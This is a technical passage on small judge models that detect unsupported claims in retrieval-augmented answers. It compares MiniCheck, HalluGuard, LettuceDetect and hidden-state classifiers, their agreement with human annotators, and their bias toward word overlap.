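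The strict rule is that an answer counts as supported only if every claim in it does. Godbole and Jia use this rule when they evaluate whole responses, and the shop's answer fails under it. If the program keeps the scores instead of turning them into verdicts, the answer's score is that of its weakest claim:

P(answer supported) = min over claims i of ( max over chunks k of P(support | chunk k, claim i) )

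The shop's answer gets a score of 0.21, the smallest of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.21. This score is useful for ranking answers, but it is not a true probability that the whole answer is supported.

*SIRIN*, a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), also lets developers choose the mean, a majority vote or learned weights as the rule. A majority vote would pass the shop's answer because two of its three claims are supported.

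The share of supported claims is useful for comparing two versions of a system over thousands of answers, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to show a particular answer to a customer. An answer with 18 claims, one of them a wrong deadline, scores 0.94, and the deadline may be the only part the customer acts on.

### Five kinds of judge

Judges differ in their training, in how much of the answer they see and in what they return.

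A prompted general model is an ordinary language model given instructions like those above. An entailment classifier is a model trained on entailment datasets. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAG checker that uses compact entailment classifiers, with no further training, and traces errors to particular chunks from their scores. MiniCheck is also trained on pairs of texts, but many of its examples are synthetic, written by language models. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier trained to reason in writing before it gives a verdict and a justification. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) introduces a token classifier of the same name that marks the unsupported words in an answer.

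| Kind of judge | Example | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) | Whatever the developer puts in the prompt | A verdict, with a probability or an explanation |
| Entailment classifier | The compact models in *Provenance* | A passage and a piece of the answer | A score for entailment |
| Verifier trained on synthetic claims | MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million) | A claim and up to about 500 words of source | A probability of support |
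| Reasoning verifier | HalluGuard (4 billion) | A document and a claim | Written reasoning, a verdict and a justification |
| Token classifier | LettuceDetect-large (396 million) | The passages, the question and the whole answer | A probability for each token of the answer |

The token classifier takes the whole answer as input, so it can resolve what "it" refers to without a rewriting step. None of the five needs access to the generator's internals, so they are easy to add to any RAG system, including one that uses a commercial model. Classifiers that read internal activations work only with generators whose activations are accessible.

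The first kind differs from the others more in training than in design. Parchiev and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth's question-answering task, first with only a prompt and then after training it on RAGTruth examples. Its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.94. Human-labelled examples like RAGTruth's are expensive, so several developers have looked for ways to make their own.

### How MiniCheck makes its training examples

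*MiniCheck* identified two weaknesses in the small checkers available in 2024. They could miss one fact in a sentence that contained several, and they had trouble with facts that depended on two sentences in the source. The developers used two methods to create training examples that targeted these weaknesses.

One method starts with a claim and generates documents to match it. The developers took about 400 claims from Wikipedia, including one that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. GPT-3.5 split each claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. For the stadium's capacity, one sentence gave the original capacity as 1,500 and the other said a renovation had doubled it. GPT-4 then wrote a document that paraphrased all the sentences, which produced a supported example.

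To get an unsupported example, the program left out one of the sentences and had GPT-4 rewrite the document. Without the sentence about the renovation, a reader can no longer conclude that the stadium holds 3,000. GPT-4 found that 53% of these shortened documents still supported the claim, so the developers dropped them. The program also paired each document with smaller parts of the claim. The document without the renovation still supports "over 5,000 members were staying at the stadium", so the model has to learn which fact is no longer supported.

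The other method started with about 300 real news articles. The program cut each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary of each chunk. The program then deleted one sentence at a time from each chunk, and GPT-4 checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. It also compared each summary with the article's other two chunks, which covered the same story but might not contain the same facts.

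Each method yielded about 7,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, choosing examples that earlier models had got wrong. They trained the model on the news examples last, to readapt it to realistic documents after the artificial ones.

Averaged over ten datasets, MiniCheck-FT5 reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The same model trained only on the ANLI examples reached 59.9%, so adding the 14,000 synthetic examples raised its score by 14.8 percentage points, even though only about 80% of the synthetic labels matched the labels agreed on by three of the developers.

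The same claim often appears twice in these examples, once with a document that supports it and once with a similar document that doesn't, so a model can't do well on them just by counting shared words. However, nearly all the synthetic unsupported examples come from removing evidence. Few, if any, come from changing a word in a correct claim, which is how the "purchase" sentence differs from the shop's policy.

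### How HalluGuard makes its training examples

To build HalluGuard's examples, Bergeron and colleagues sampled 250,000 ordinary web pages and filtered them down to 86,024, according to their 2025 preprint. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, then rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a letter, a product review or a meeting summary, to keep the judge from adapting only to web prose.

The same model wrote one claim for each document. Half of the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter added something that could not be confirmed from it. For a report that Apple's shares had reached a record high, the contradicting claim was that they "fell sharply", and the unconfirmable claim was that the record high was due to demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets.

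These fabrications are probably easier to catch than the ones that matter most in practice, because the prompt asked for contradicting claims that were "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read". The "purchase" sentence is hard to catch because it seems correct on a quick read.

To train the judge to explain its verdicts, Bergeron and colleagues had Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B (600 million) answer the same question about each claim. The training data always presented the larger model's response as the better one. Because the larger model's response is sometimes worse, they removed cases where its verdict disagreed with the label. Two other large models then compared the responses in each remaining pair without being told which model wrote which. The researchers kept only the 75,360 pairs in which both chose the larger model's response.

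The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs using odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Training took 16 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

The published version of *HalluGuard* reports a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact and 77.1% across the whole benchmark. The preprint reports slightly lower figures, 84.0% and 75.7%, but also shows what each part of the method contributed. Without the written reasoning, the score across the benchmark fell from 75.7% to 67.6%. The reasoning takes extra time because the model has to write it all out before reaching a verdict.

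The training itself seems to have added less. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 83.7% on RAGTruth with the same prompt and its reasoning switched on, 0.3 points below the preprint's HalluGuard. The gain was larger on some other datasets, including 11.2 points on one made from Wikipedia claims.

When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred responses, without comparing them to rejected ones, it scored 48.1%, which is below chance. Much of the drop may come from outputs in the wrong format, which the test counts as errors. The model is unlikely to have learned to give wrong verdicts.

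### How LettuceDetect labels tokens

LettuceDetect learns from the words that RAGTruth's annotators marked as unsupported, so it needs no synthetic claims. According to one RAGTruth source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The model's answer was that it "splits the highest 75%", and the annotators marked the words "highest 75%".

Kovács and Recski join the passages, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens. During training, every token of the answer has a label, 1 if it falls within a marked span and 0 if it does not. The tokens of the passages and the question have no labels and don't count towards the training error, but the model still reads them. For the "purchase" sentence, the labels would look like this if each word were one token:

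| Returns | are | accepted | within | 30 | days | of | purchase | if | the | item | is | unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The underlying model is ModernBERT, an encoder. An encoder reads the whole input at once, unlike a model that writes text from left to right, so its score for "purchase" can use the words on both sides of it and "delivery" in the passage. ModernBERT gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported, and the program joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into one highlighted span.

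A smaller version has 150 million parameters, and the two versions process 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics card. On RAGTruth, the larger version's F1 was 0.79 for deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported content and 0.59 for identifying the unsupported characters. It often correctly flags an answer without marking exactly the words a person would.

A judge that labels words has no wrong word to mark when an answer misleads by leaving out a condition, such as the requirement that the jacket be unused. The other kinds of judge don't have this limitation.

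The method also needs answers with marked words, which are scarce outside English. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses a language model to write wrong answers with the errors already labelled, then trains detectors on them for languages including Danish and Icelandic. As with any synthetic errors, these may not resemble the ones that real systems make.

### Where wording can change the verdict

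An answer's wording can affect the result before the claim reaches the judge. A splitter that rewrites sentences may keep the condition "if the item is unused" but drop it when it is worded "provided you have not used it". The judge would then reject the claim because of the splitter's error.

The search for evidence is also sensitive to wording. Suppose the shop's help page also says:

> If an item has not arrived, you have 30 days to tell us.

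This passage has nothing to do with returns, but it shares eight distinct words with the original paraphrase ("You can send an item back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it"), while the correct passage shares only three. A program that counted shared words would select the wrong passage for the judge, which would correctly classify it as not supporting the claim. TF-IDF gives common words like "you" and "to" less weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

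*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that it can be searched by meaning, still favour passages that repeat the query's wording, sometimes over passages that contain the evidence. This gives an advantage to fabrications that copy the source's wording, because the search then finds the passage they distort.

Finally, wording can sway the judge even when it has the right claim and passage. Godbole and Jia found that the five judges they tested tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source and to accept unsupported claims that shared many. In the invented scores above, the paraphrase got 0.91 and the "purchase" sentence got 0.38. A judge that relied heavily on shared words might instead give them 0.40 and 0.80 and get both wrong.

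A developer can look for the cause of a false alarm by giving the judge the original sentence and the full passage. If the false alarm disappears, the splitter or the search caused it, and if it remains, the problem is in the judge or the label.

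## How often small judges agree with human annotators

### With and without the source

Giving a judge the source document can improve its accuracy far more than using a better model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave claims from LLM-AggreFact to two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5) and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the document added about 20 points to balanced accuracy. With the document, the three models scored within about 2 points of each other, from 77.5% to 79.5%, although the most expensive costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. None of them is a small judge, but there is no obvious reason why a small judge would benefit less from the source.

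Giving the judge the document reduced false alarms from 43% to 15% of supported claims. Together with the balanced accuracies, the 15% rate implies that the judge still missed 26% to 30% of unsupported claims.

On FRANK, a set of news summaries with human labels for each sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the article only because it raised fewer false alarms. Without the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones, so its high recall did not make it a useful judge. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones.

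A judge can do worse with the wrong source than with no source. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked RAGTruth answers against passages retrieved for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer to 20.9. These counts are high because the judge listed every error it suspected, in three separate runs. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. This is encouraging for small judges that can read only a few hundred words at a time, provided the search finds the right sentences.

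### Small judges before and after training

Parchiev and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) improved its judgments on other tasks as well as question answering. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged, and compared it with GPT-5.4-mini, a larger commercial model that they only prompted. The table gives the AUROC for whole answers on RAGTruth's three tasks and on Qwen3-4B's own answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset.

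| Task | Qwen3-4B, prompt only | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | GPT-5.4-mini, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth: answers to questions | 0.761 | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| RAGTruth: news summaries | 0.642 | 0.918 | 0.820 |
| RAGTruth: business descriptions | 0.790 | 0.934 | 0.868 |
| SQuAD 2.0: answers to questions | 0.636 | 0.870 | 0.846 |

Fine-tuning moved the small model from well behind the larger one to ahead of it on all four tasks. But the fine-tuned model had learned from labelled examples like the test items, and GPT-5.4-mini had not. It probably learned some of the annotators' conventions, such as their rule about empty Wi-Fi fields, which a model is unlikely to guess from a short prompt. A developer whose annotators follow other rules can expect a smaller gain.

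The training method matters too. Parchiev and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune ModernBERT-large, the encoder behind LettuceDetect-large (396 million parameters), and it scored only 0.622 on the summaries. LettuceDetect-large, which was trained on word-level labels, scored 0.746 on the same summaries when Rathmayr and colleagues tested it.

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested four general models with only a prompt. They asked each model whether any part of a RAGTruth answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score. Qwen2.5 3B reached an AUROC of 0.661 and Qwen2.5 14B reached 0.728. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.418, below chance, so it tended to give supported answers higher scores than unsupported ones.

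These figures are low partly because the researchers used one prompt without adapting it to any of the models, and they describe the results as lower bounds. The 3-billion-parameter model almost never said "Yes", whatever the answer it was judging contained. A small model without extra training can probably judge better than its immediate yes-or-no responses suggest. In HalluGuard's tests, Qwen3-4B scored 83.7% without extra training when it could reason in writing first, although those tests used single claims and measured balanced accuracy.

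A purpose-built judge can also do badly outside the conditions it was built for. MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million parameters) was trained on single claims. When Rathmayr and colleagues gave it whole answers, it scored 0.663 on three tasks combined, but only 0.490 to 0.605 within each task. The combined score is higher because the tasks have very different error rates, from 18% to 64% of answers. A judge can raise its combined score by rating every answer from the task with the most errors as more suspect, even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones within that task.

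### Reading a verdict from hidden states

The four general models did much better when Rathmayr and colleagues didn't ask them for a verdict at all. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. These numbers are the model's working representation of the text, and they may contain information that doesn't show up in its yes or no. The method works like this:

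1. The model reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, and writes nothing.
2. A program takes the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the model, keeps only those for the answer's tokens, and averages them. For Qwen2.5 3B, the result is a single list of 2,048 numbers.
3. The program puts the numbers on a common scale and compresses them to 512, keeping the combinations that vary most between answers.
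4. A linear classifier multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

The last step is ordinary logistic regression:

P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 512 numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probability is 0.5 when w·x + b is 0 and about 0.88 when it is 2. The researchers chose w and b to fit the human labels on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses and did not change the language model.

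On RAGTruth's test responses, the classifier scored from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B to 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. For every model, it scored at least 0.166 higher than asking the model outright did. The compression in step 3 helped because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise 15,090 examples. Without compression or any other adjustment, the 14B model's classifier ranked the training responses almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on the test responses.

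Small models' hidden states may contain information about whether an answer is supported that their prompted judgments don't reflect, since the classifier is very simple and can only use information that the hidden states already contain in a simple form. But the classifier was trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and the prompted models were given none, so this training could also explain some of the difference in their results.

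Parchiev and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they trained both kinds of judge on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.918 to 0.935 across the three tasks, while the best classifier on Qwen3-4B's hidden states scored 0.828 to 0.880. Most of the hidden-state classifiers' advantage over prompting the model directly therefore probably comes from training on RAGTruth, and their main benefit is that this training takes little compute. Fitting a classifier took Rathmayr and colleagues 14 to 50 minutes per model on one data-centre graphics card.

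The classifier also makes different errors from LettuceDetect-large, a judge that labels words. Averaging the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, higher than either reached alone.

### Equal scores, different errors

Godbole and Jia compared the claims flagged by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (7 billion parameters) and GPT-4 Turbo, which have similar scores on LLM-AggreFact (77.4% and 76.2%). They measured overlap by dividing the number of claims both judges flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each judge flags 30 claims and 18 are the same, they flag 42 different claims in total and the overlap is 18/42, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9, counting RAGTruth as four datasets, as the researchers did. A developer who read the flagged claims to diagnose a RAG system would often see a different list depending on the judge.

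The judges also differed in the kind of error they made. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to expert-curated questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy with nearly the opposite rates. On 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, that would give roughly these results:

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
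|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32 | 47 | about 60% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | about 47 | about 32 | about 60% |

Newer models show the same pattern. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines three unnamed models. On a sample of 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, one of the three, a fast model that returns only a probability, had a balanced accuracy of 78.7%. Another, a general-purpose frontier model, had 79.6%. The fast model missed 32% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 10% of supported ones. For the frontier model, both rates were about 20%.

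Some of this difference comes from the cut-off, which was a score of at least 0.5 for each model to count a claim as supported. A higher cut-off would make the fast model stricter. Published comparisons rarely tune the cut-off for each judge, so a reader who needs to limit one kind of error has to look at both rates.

A model with good balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. The RAGTruth portion of the LLM-AggreFact test set contains 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones, and the fast model had a balanced accuracy of 85.8% on it. Based on the published rates, the model correctly flagged about 1,000 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 1,100 supported ones, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

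### How often people and models agree at TREC

For the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained assessors judged answers from dozens of RAG systems. The assessors and GPT-4o each compared answer sentences with the first passage cited and labelled them as having full, partial or no support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentences. If both had chosen labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 34%.

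Many of the disagreements involved partial support. Under the usual rule that one unsupported detail makes a sentence unsupported, partial support and no support count as the same verdict. Agreement calculated from the published figures is then about 74%. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy would also be about 74% if the assessors were always right.

A new reader judged 537 of the sentences on which GPT-4o and the human assessor had disagreed. When the assessor had not seen GPT-4o's label, the new reader agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the assessor 31% of the time, and with neither 18% of the time. Some assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

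This suggests that one person's careful reading is not a very reliable standard, but the evidence comes from a single extra reader. Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed sentences to Llama 3.1 405B, which agreed with GPT-4o much more often than the new reader did. The two models may share some errors, so Llama's agreement is weak support for GPT-4o's judgments.

Agreement rose to 72% on another 4,165 sentences, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Those sentences came from different topics, and people tend to accept a suggestion unless it is obviously wrong, so the 56% is the better estimate of independent agreement.

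GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much more closely about which systems were best. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, so, ignoring ties, they ordered about nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out when a system's score is an average over hundreds of sentences.

The 2025 results were similar with a different model, GPT-OSS 120B (about 120 billion parameters). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports strong agreement between the model and the human assessors on the overall ranking of systems, with more scatter on individual questions. GPT-OSS 120B also gave every system a higher support score than the assessors did. One system scored 0.41 with the assessors and 0.68 with the model, which moved it from 28th place to 16th. The model's ranking was a fair guide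 to which systems were better, but its support scores were much too high.

Neither year's comparison included a small judge. The results mainly show how much disagreement there can be even with trained assessors and much larger models.

### Where small judges stand now

The table shows the six highest averages on the public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson recorded them. All figures are balanced accuracies in per cent. The last three columns show scores on datasets of answers to questions. LFQA contains long-form answers, ClaimVerify contains answers from AI search engines, and ExpertQA is the dataset on which GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter judge made opposite errors.

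| Judge | Parameters | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth | LFQA | ClaimVerify | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 75.9 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not listed | 78.7 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 76.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | not listed | 78.5 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 76.8 | 60.2 |
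| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 88.9 | 82.7 | 71.4 | 60.1 |

The only model in the table known to be small, nimble-v4, trails the same developer's nimble-v4-max by an average of 1.7 points. That average understates the difference for RAG. The two models are within half a point of each other on five of the eleven datasets, but nimble-v4 is 6.3 points behind on LFQA and 4.5 behind on ClaimVerify. Those two datasets account for more than half of the total gap, and many RAG systems produce long answers to questions, like those in LFQA. On RAGTruth, the difference is only 1.6 points.

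Frontier models don't seem to do much better. The unnamed frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested scored 79.6%, about the same as nimble-v4-max, although they tested it on a sample of about a tenth of the claims. They also summarise RAIM, a 2026 system that combines ten judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge on eight datasets, at about 1/64 of the price. The best small judges now probably score two or three points below the best large ones on average, and further below on some kinds of answer.

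Small judges have improved little recently on this benchmark. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had already reached 77.4% when Godbole and Jia tested it, and HalluGuard, with 4 billion parameters, reached 77.1%. Wrong and debatable labels may be holding down all the scores. All six judges in the table score between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, which could be due to its labels as well as the models.

Small differences in rank mean very little. Hobbs and Hinson's product, sold by a company they co-founded, scored 79.51%, narrowly above every published average, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives Jev an equally wide interval, 77.6% to 79.6%. Comparing two judges on the same claims is more precise. When Hobbs and Hinson did this with their product and one of its component models, the lead of 1.7 points had an interval of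 0.8 to 2.5. The similar gap between the two Nimble models is therefore probably real.

Comparisons between papers are riskier because the papers may use different samples of the claims. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the fast model scored 78.7% on the sample of 2,992 claims and 77.9% on the full test set, which is about as large as the difference between the first and third models in the table. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on some of them.

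### New datasets and new domains

A judge's error rates on one dataset are a poor guide to its error rates on another. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the fast model used the same cut-off on every dataset. It raised false alarms on 2% of supported claims about media interviews and 30% of those in ExpertQA, and its miss rate ranged from 16% on one dataset of chatbot answers to 63% on multi-sentence news summaries. Godbole and Jia found similar variation, and the same judge could be too strict on one dataset and too lenient on another.

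Training on one dataset helps on others, but unevenly. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth-trained classifiers to HaluEval, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for answers to questions, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The lower dialogue scores are unsurprising because RAGTruth contains no dialogue. But the classifiers also did worse on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's, where they scored 0.770 to 0.838, so training on a task did not guarantee good results on the same task in a new dataset.

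Changing the generator seems to matter less. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of RAGTruth's six generators out of the training data, the classifier's AUROC on that generator's answers changed by about 0.02 at most. But all six generators date from 2023, so the test provides little evidence about the subtler errors of current models. The classifier did worse on the strongest generator, GPT-4, where its AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.916 on Llama 2 13B. GPT-4's answers contained far fewer errors, and the classifier's F1 on them was only about 0.40 at the default cut-off.

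The best type of judge can change with the subject. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five detectors on six datasets covering finance, medicine and general knowledge. Prometheus 2, a judge built from eight 7-billion-parameter components, was among the best two on medical research questions. Sardana found Prometheus 2 of little use on questions that required counting or arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage, where GPT-4o-mini with a simple scoring prompt came second. The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the passages supported them. Cleanlab hosts the study's code, and its own product came first or joint first on most of the datasets, so the change in order among the other detectors is more informative than the winner.

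*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a checker built from DeBERTa-v3-large, an entailment model with about 435 million parameters. The checker compares each claim with the source sentences. In one comparison, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for a language model given the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which restate their source in other words, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, barely better than chance.

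## Correct paraphrases judged unsupported

The help page supports everything in the shop's paraphrase, "You can send an item back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it." A judge that rejects the sentence raises a false alarm. The usual explanation is that judges look for shared words and find few of them in a paraphrase. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Judges rely partly on word overlap. If a passage supports two claims equally, a judge is more likely to reject the one that shares fewer words with it.
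2. A paraphrase shares fewer words with the passage than a copy does, but the passage supports both equally.
3. Judges therefore reject correct paraphrases more often than correct copies.

The second premise is true more or less by definition. The first is about how particular models behave, so it needs testing and could be true of some judges but not others.

### Measuring the overlap

ROUGE-2 precision, the measure of word overlap used here, is the share of a claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the passage. The paraphrase has 19 words and so 18 pairs ("you can", "can send" and so on). Only "30 days" also occurs in the passage, so the overlap is 1/18, or 0.06. The "purchase" sentence has 12 pairs, and only "of purchase" and "purchase if" are missing from the passage, so its overlap is 10/12, or 0.83.

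Here are those two sentences alongside three other ways of stating the policy:

| Sentence | Supported? | Shared pairs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the item is unused. | Yes | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the product is unused. | Yes | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase if the item is unused. | No | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
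| Unused items can be returned within 30 days of delivery. | Yes | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |
| You can send an item back up to 30 days after it arrives, provided you have not used it. | Yes | 1 of 18 | 0.06 |

Replacing "item" with "product" reduces overlap as much as replacing "delivery" with "purchase", although only the second change matters to a customer. A cut-off high enough to reject the "purchase" sentence would also reject three of the four supported sentences.

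Some checks use overlap openly. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose screening summaries with a ratio:

AR = ((1 − overlap of the summary) / (1 − overlap of a human-written reference))³

A summary with a ratio above 2 is marked as at high risk of hallucination. Suppose the shop's reference answer is "Unused items can be returned within 30 days of delivery." The paraphrase then scores (0.94/0.56)³, or about 4.9, so it is marked high risk. The "purchase" sentence scores about 0.03, which puts it in the group with the least new wording. In a test on 50 news articles, 22 of one model's summaries scored above 2. Katwe and colleagues intend the mark to prompt human review, and they did not check how many of the 22 summaries the articles supported.

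A language model given both texts may well accept that an item "arrives" when the shop delivers it, even though the wording differs. Tests need to measure how far its verdict still depends on shared words.

### How verdicts change with overlap

Godbole and Jia tested this on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact. They sorted the claims by task into five groups, such as summaries and long answers to questions, and divided each group into five bins by overlap. For each bin, they measured the share of supported claims that a judge passed and the share of unsupported claims that it flagged. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models with 7 billion, 770 million and about 355 million parameters.

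All five judges tended to pass fewer of the supported claims when overlap was low. When overlap was high, they flagged fewer of the unsupported claims, and only about half of those in summaries and long answers. This is what we would expect if the first premise were true.

The paper plots the drop in supported claims that the judges pass but gives no figures for it. Its error rates on two sets of news summaries give a rough idea of how large the drop is. Models trained on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail mostly copy, while models trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, reword much more. Katwe and colleagues measured one model of each kind and found that 97% of the words in the CNN/Daily Mail model's summaries also occurred in the article, compared with 68% for the XSum model. The table shows the judges' errors on summaries from similar models.

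| Judge | False alarms, CNN | False alarms, XSum | Misses, CNN | Misses, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 28% | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 32% | 59% | 26% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 6% | 28% | 70% | 25% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million | 10% | 27% | 59% | 37% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 15% | 40% | 66% | 26% |

Every judge raised more false alarms on the reworded summaries and missed more errors in the copied ones. GPT-4 Turbo's results changed about as much as the small judges' did, so a larger model is not an obvious remedy.

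But the two sets differ in more than wording, and these differences could account for part of the gap. An XSum summary condenses a whole article into one sentence, while the CNN items are whole summaries averaging about three sentences, which gives a judge more places to overlook an error. Human annotators also found about half of the XSum summaries unsupported, compared with 4% to 18% in the CNN set, depending on the model that wrote them.

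### Low overlap may go with harder claims

The same objection applies to the bins. Suppose a jacket arrived on 15 June and the assistant, which can see the delivery date, writes "Your deadline is 15 July." That sentence shares no word pair with the returns passage. A judge might reject it because the judge is bad at dates, in which case rewording the sentence would not help.

Low-overlap claims may also have less accurate labels. A copied sentence is easy to label, but careful readers can disagree about whether "the easiest place from which to enter Syria" supports "a common route into Syria". Some apparent false alarms in the lowest-overlap bins will therefore come from labeling errors or disagreements about how strictly to read. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate labels.

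Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked at surface features more broadly. They trained a very small neural network to predict human labels from features such as word overlap, the share of names that also occur in the source, and the length of the summary relative to the source. The network could not check whether a claim was true to its source. They then used its predictions to sort other summaries by difficulty:

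- Easy: the network was right and fairly confident.
- Medium: the network was right with low confidence, or wrong with very low confidence.
- Hard: the network was wrong and not close to undecided.

A copied, correct sentence would usually be easy to judge. The shop's paraphrase and the "purchase" sentence would both probably be hard, because their word overlap with the source suggests the wrong answer.

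All six judges in the study did best on the easy summaries and substantially worse on the hard ones. Performance fell sharply for two older judges, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. It fell less for UniEval, the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model that the researchers only prompted.

This is more evidence that judges do badly when surface features are misleading, but it doesn't answer the objection. If an annotator wrongly marks a copied, correct sentence as unsupported, the small network will confidently predict that it is supported. The sentence then counts as hard, and a judge that correctly labels it as supported is scored as wrong.

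### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

A better test changes only the wording of a claim and keeps the passage and the facts the same. Neither a harder inference nor a worse label can then explain a change in the score.

Ramprasad and Wallace started with summaries that people had labelled unsupported and then corrected with as few edits as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite each uncorrected summary in ways that should not affect support, such as paraphrasing it, simplifying it or reordering its sentences. A good judge should score the corrected version higher than the uncorrected summary, and the rewrites about the same as it.

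Harmless edits changed the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore too much, and some judges' scores changed more after a harmless edit than after a real correction. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully when a person corrected the summary. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the ideal, since it consistently rated the corrected versions higher and its scores changed little after harmless edits.

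The original summaries were unsupported, however, so a judge that lowered its score after a rewrite did not raise a false alarm. The experiment shows that wording can change a judge's score, but not how often rewording makes a judge reject a supported summary it had passed.

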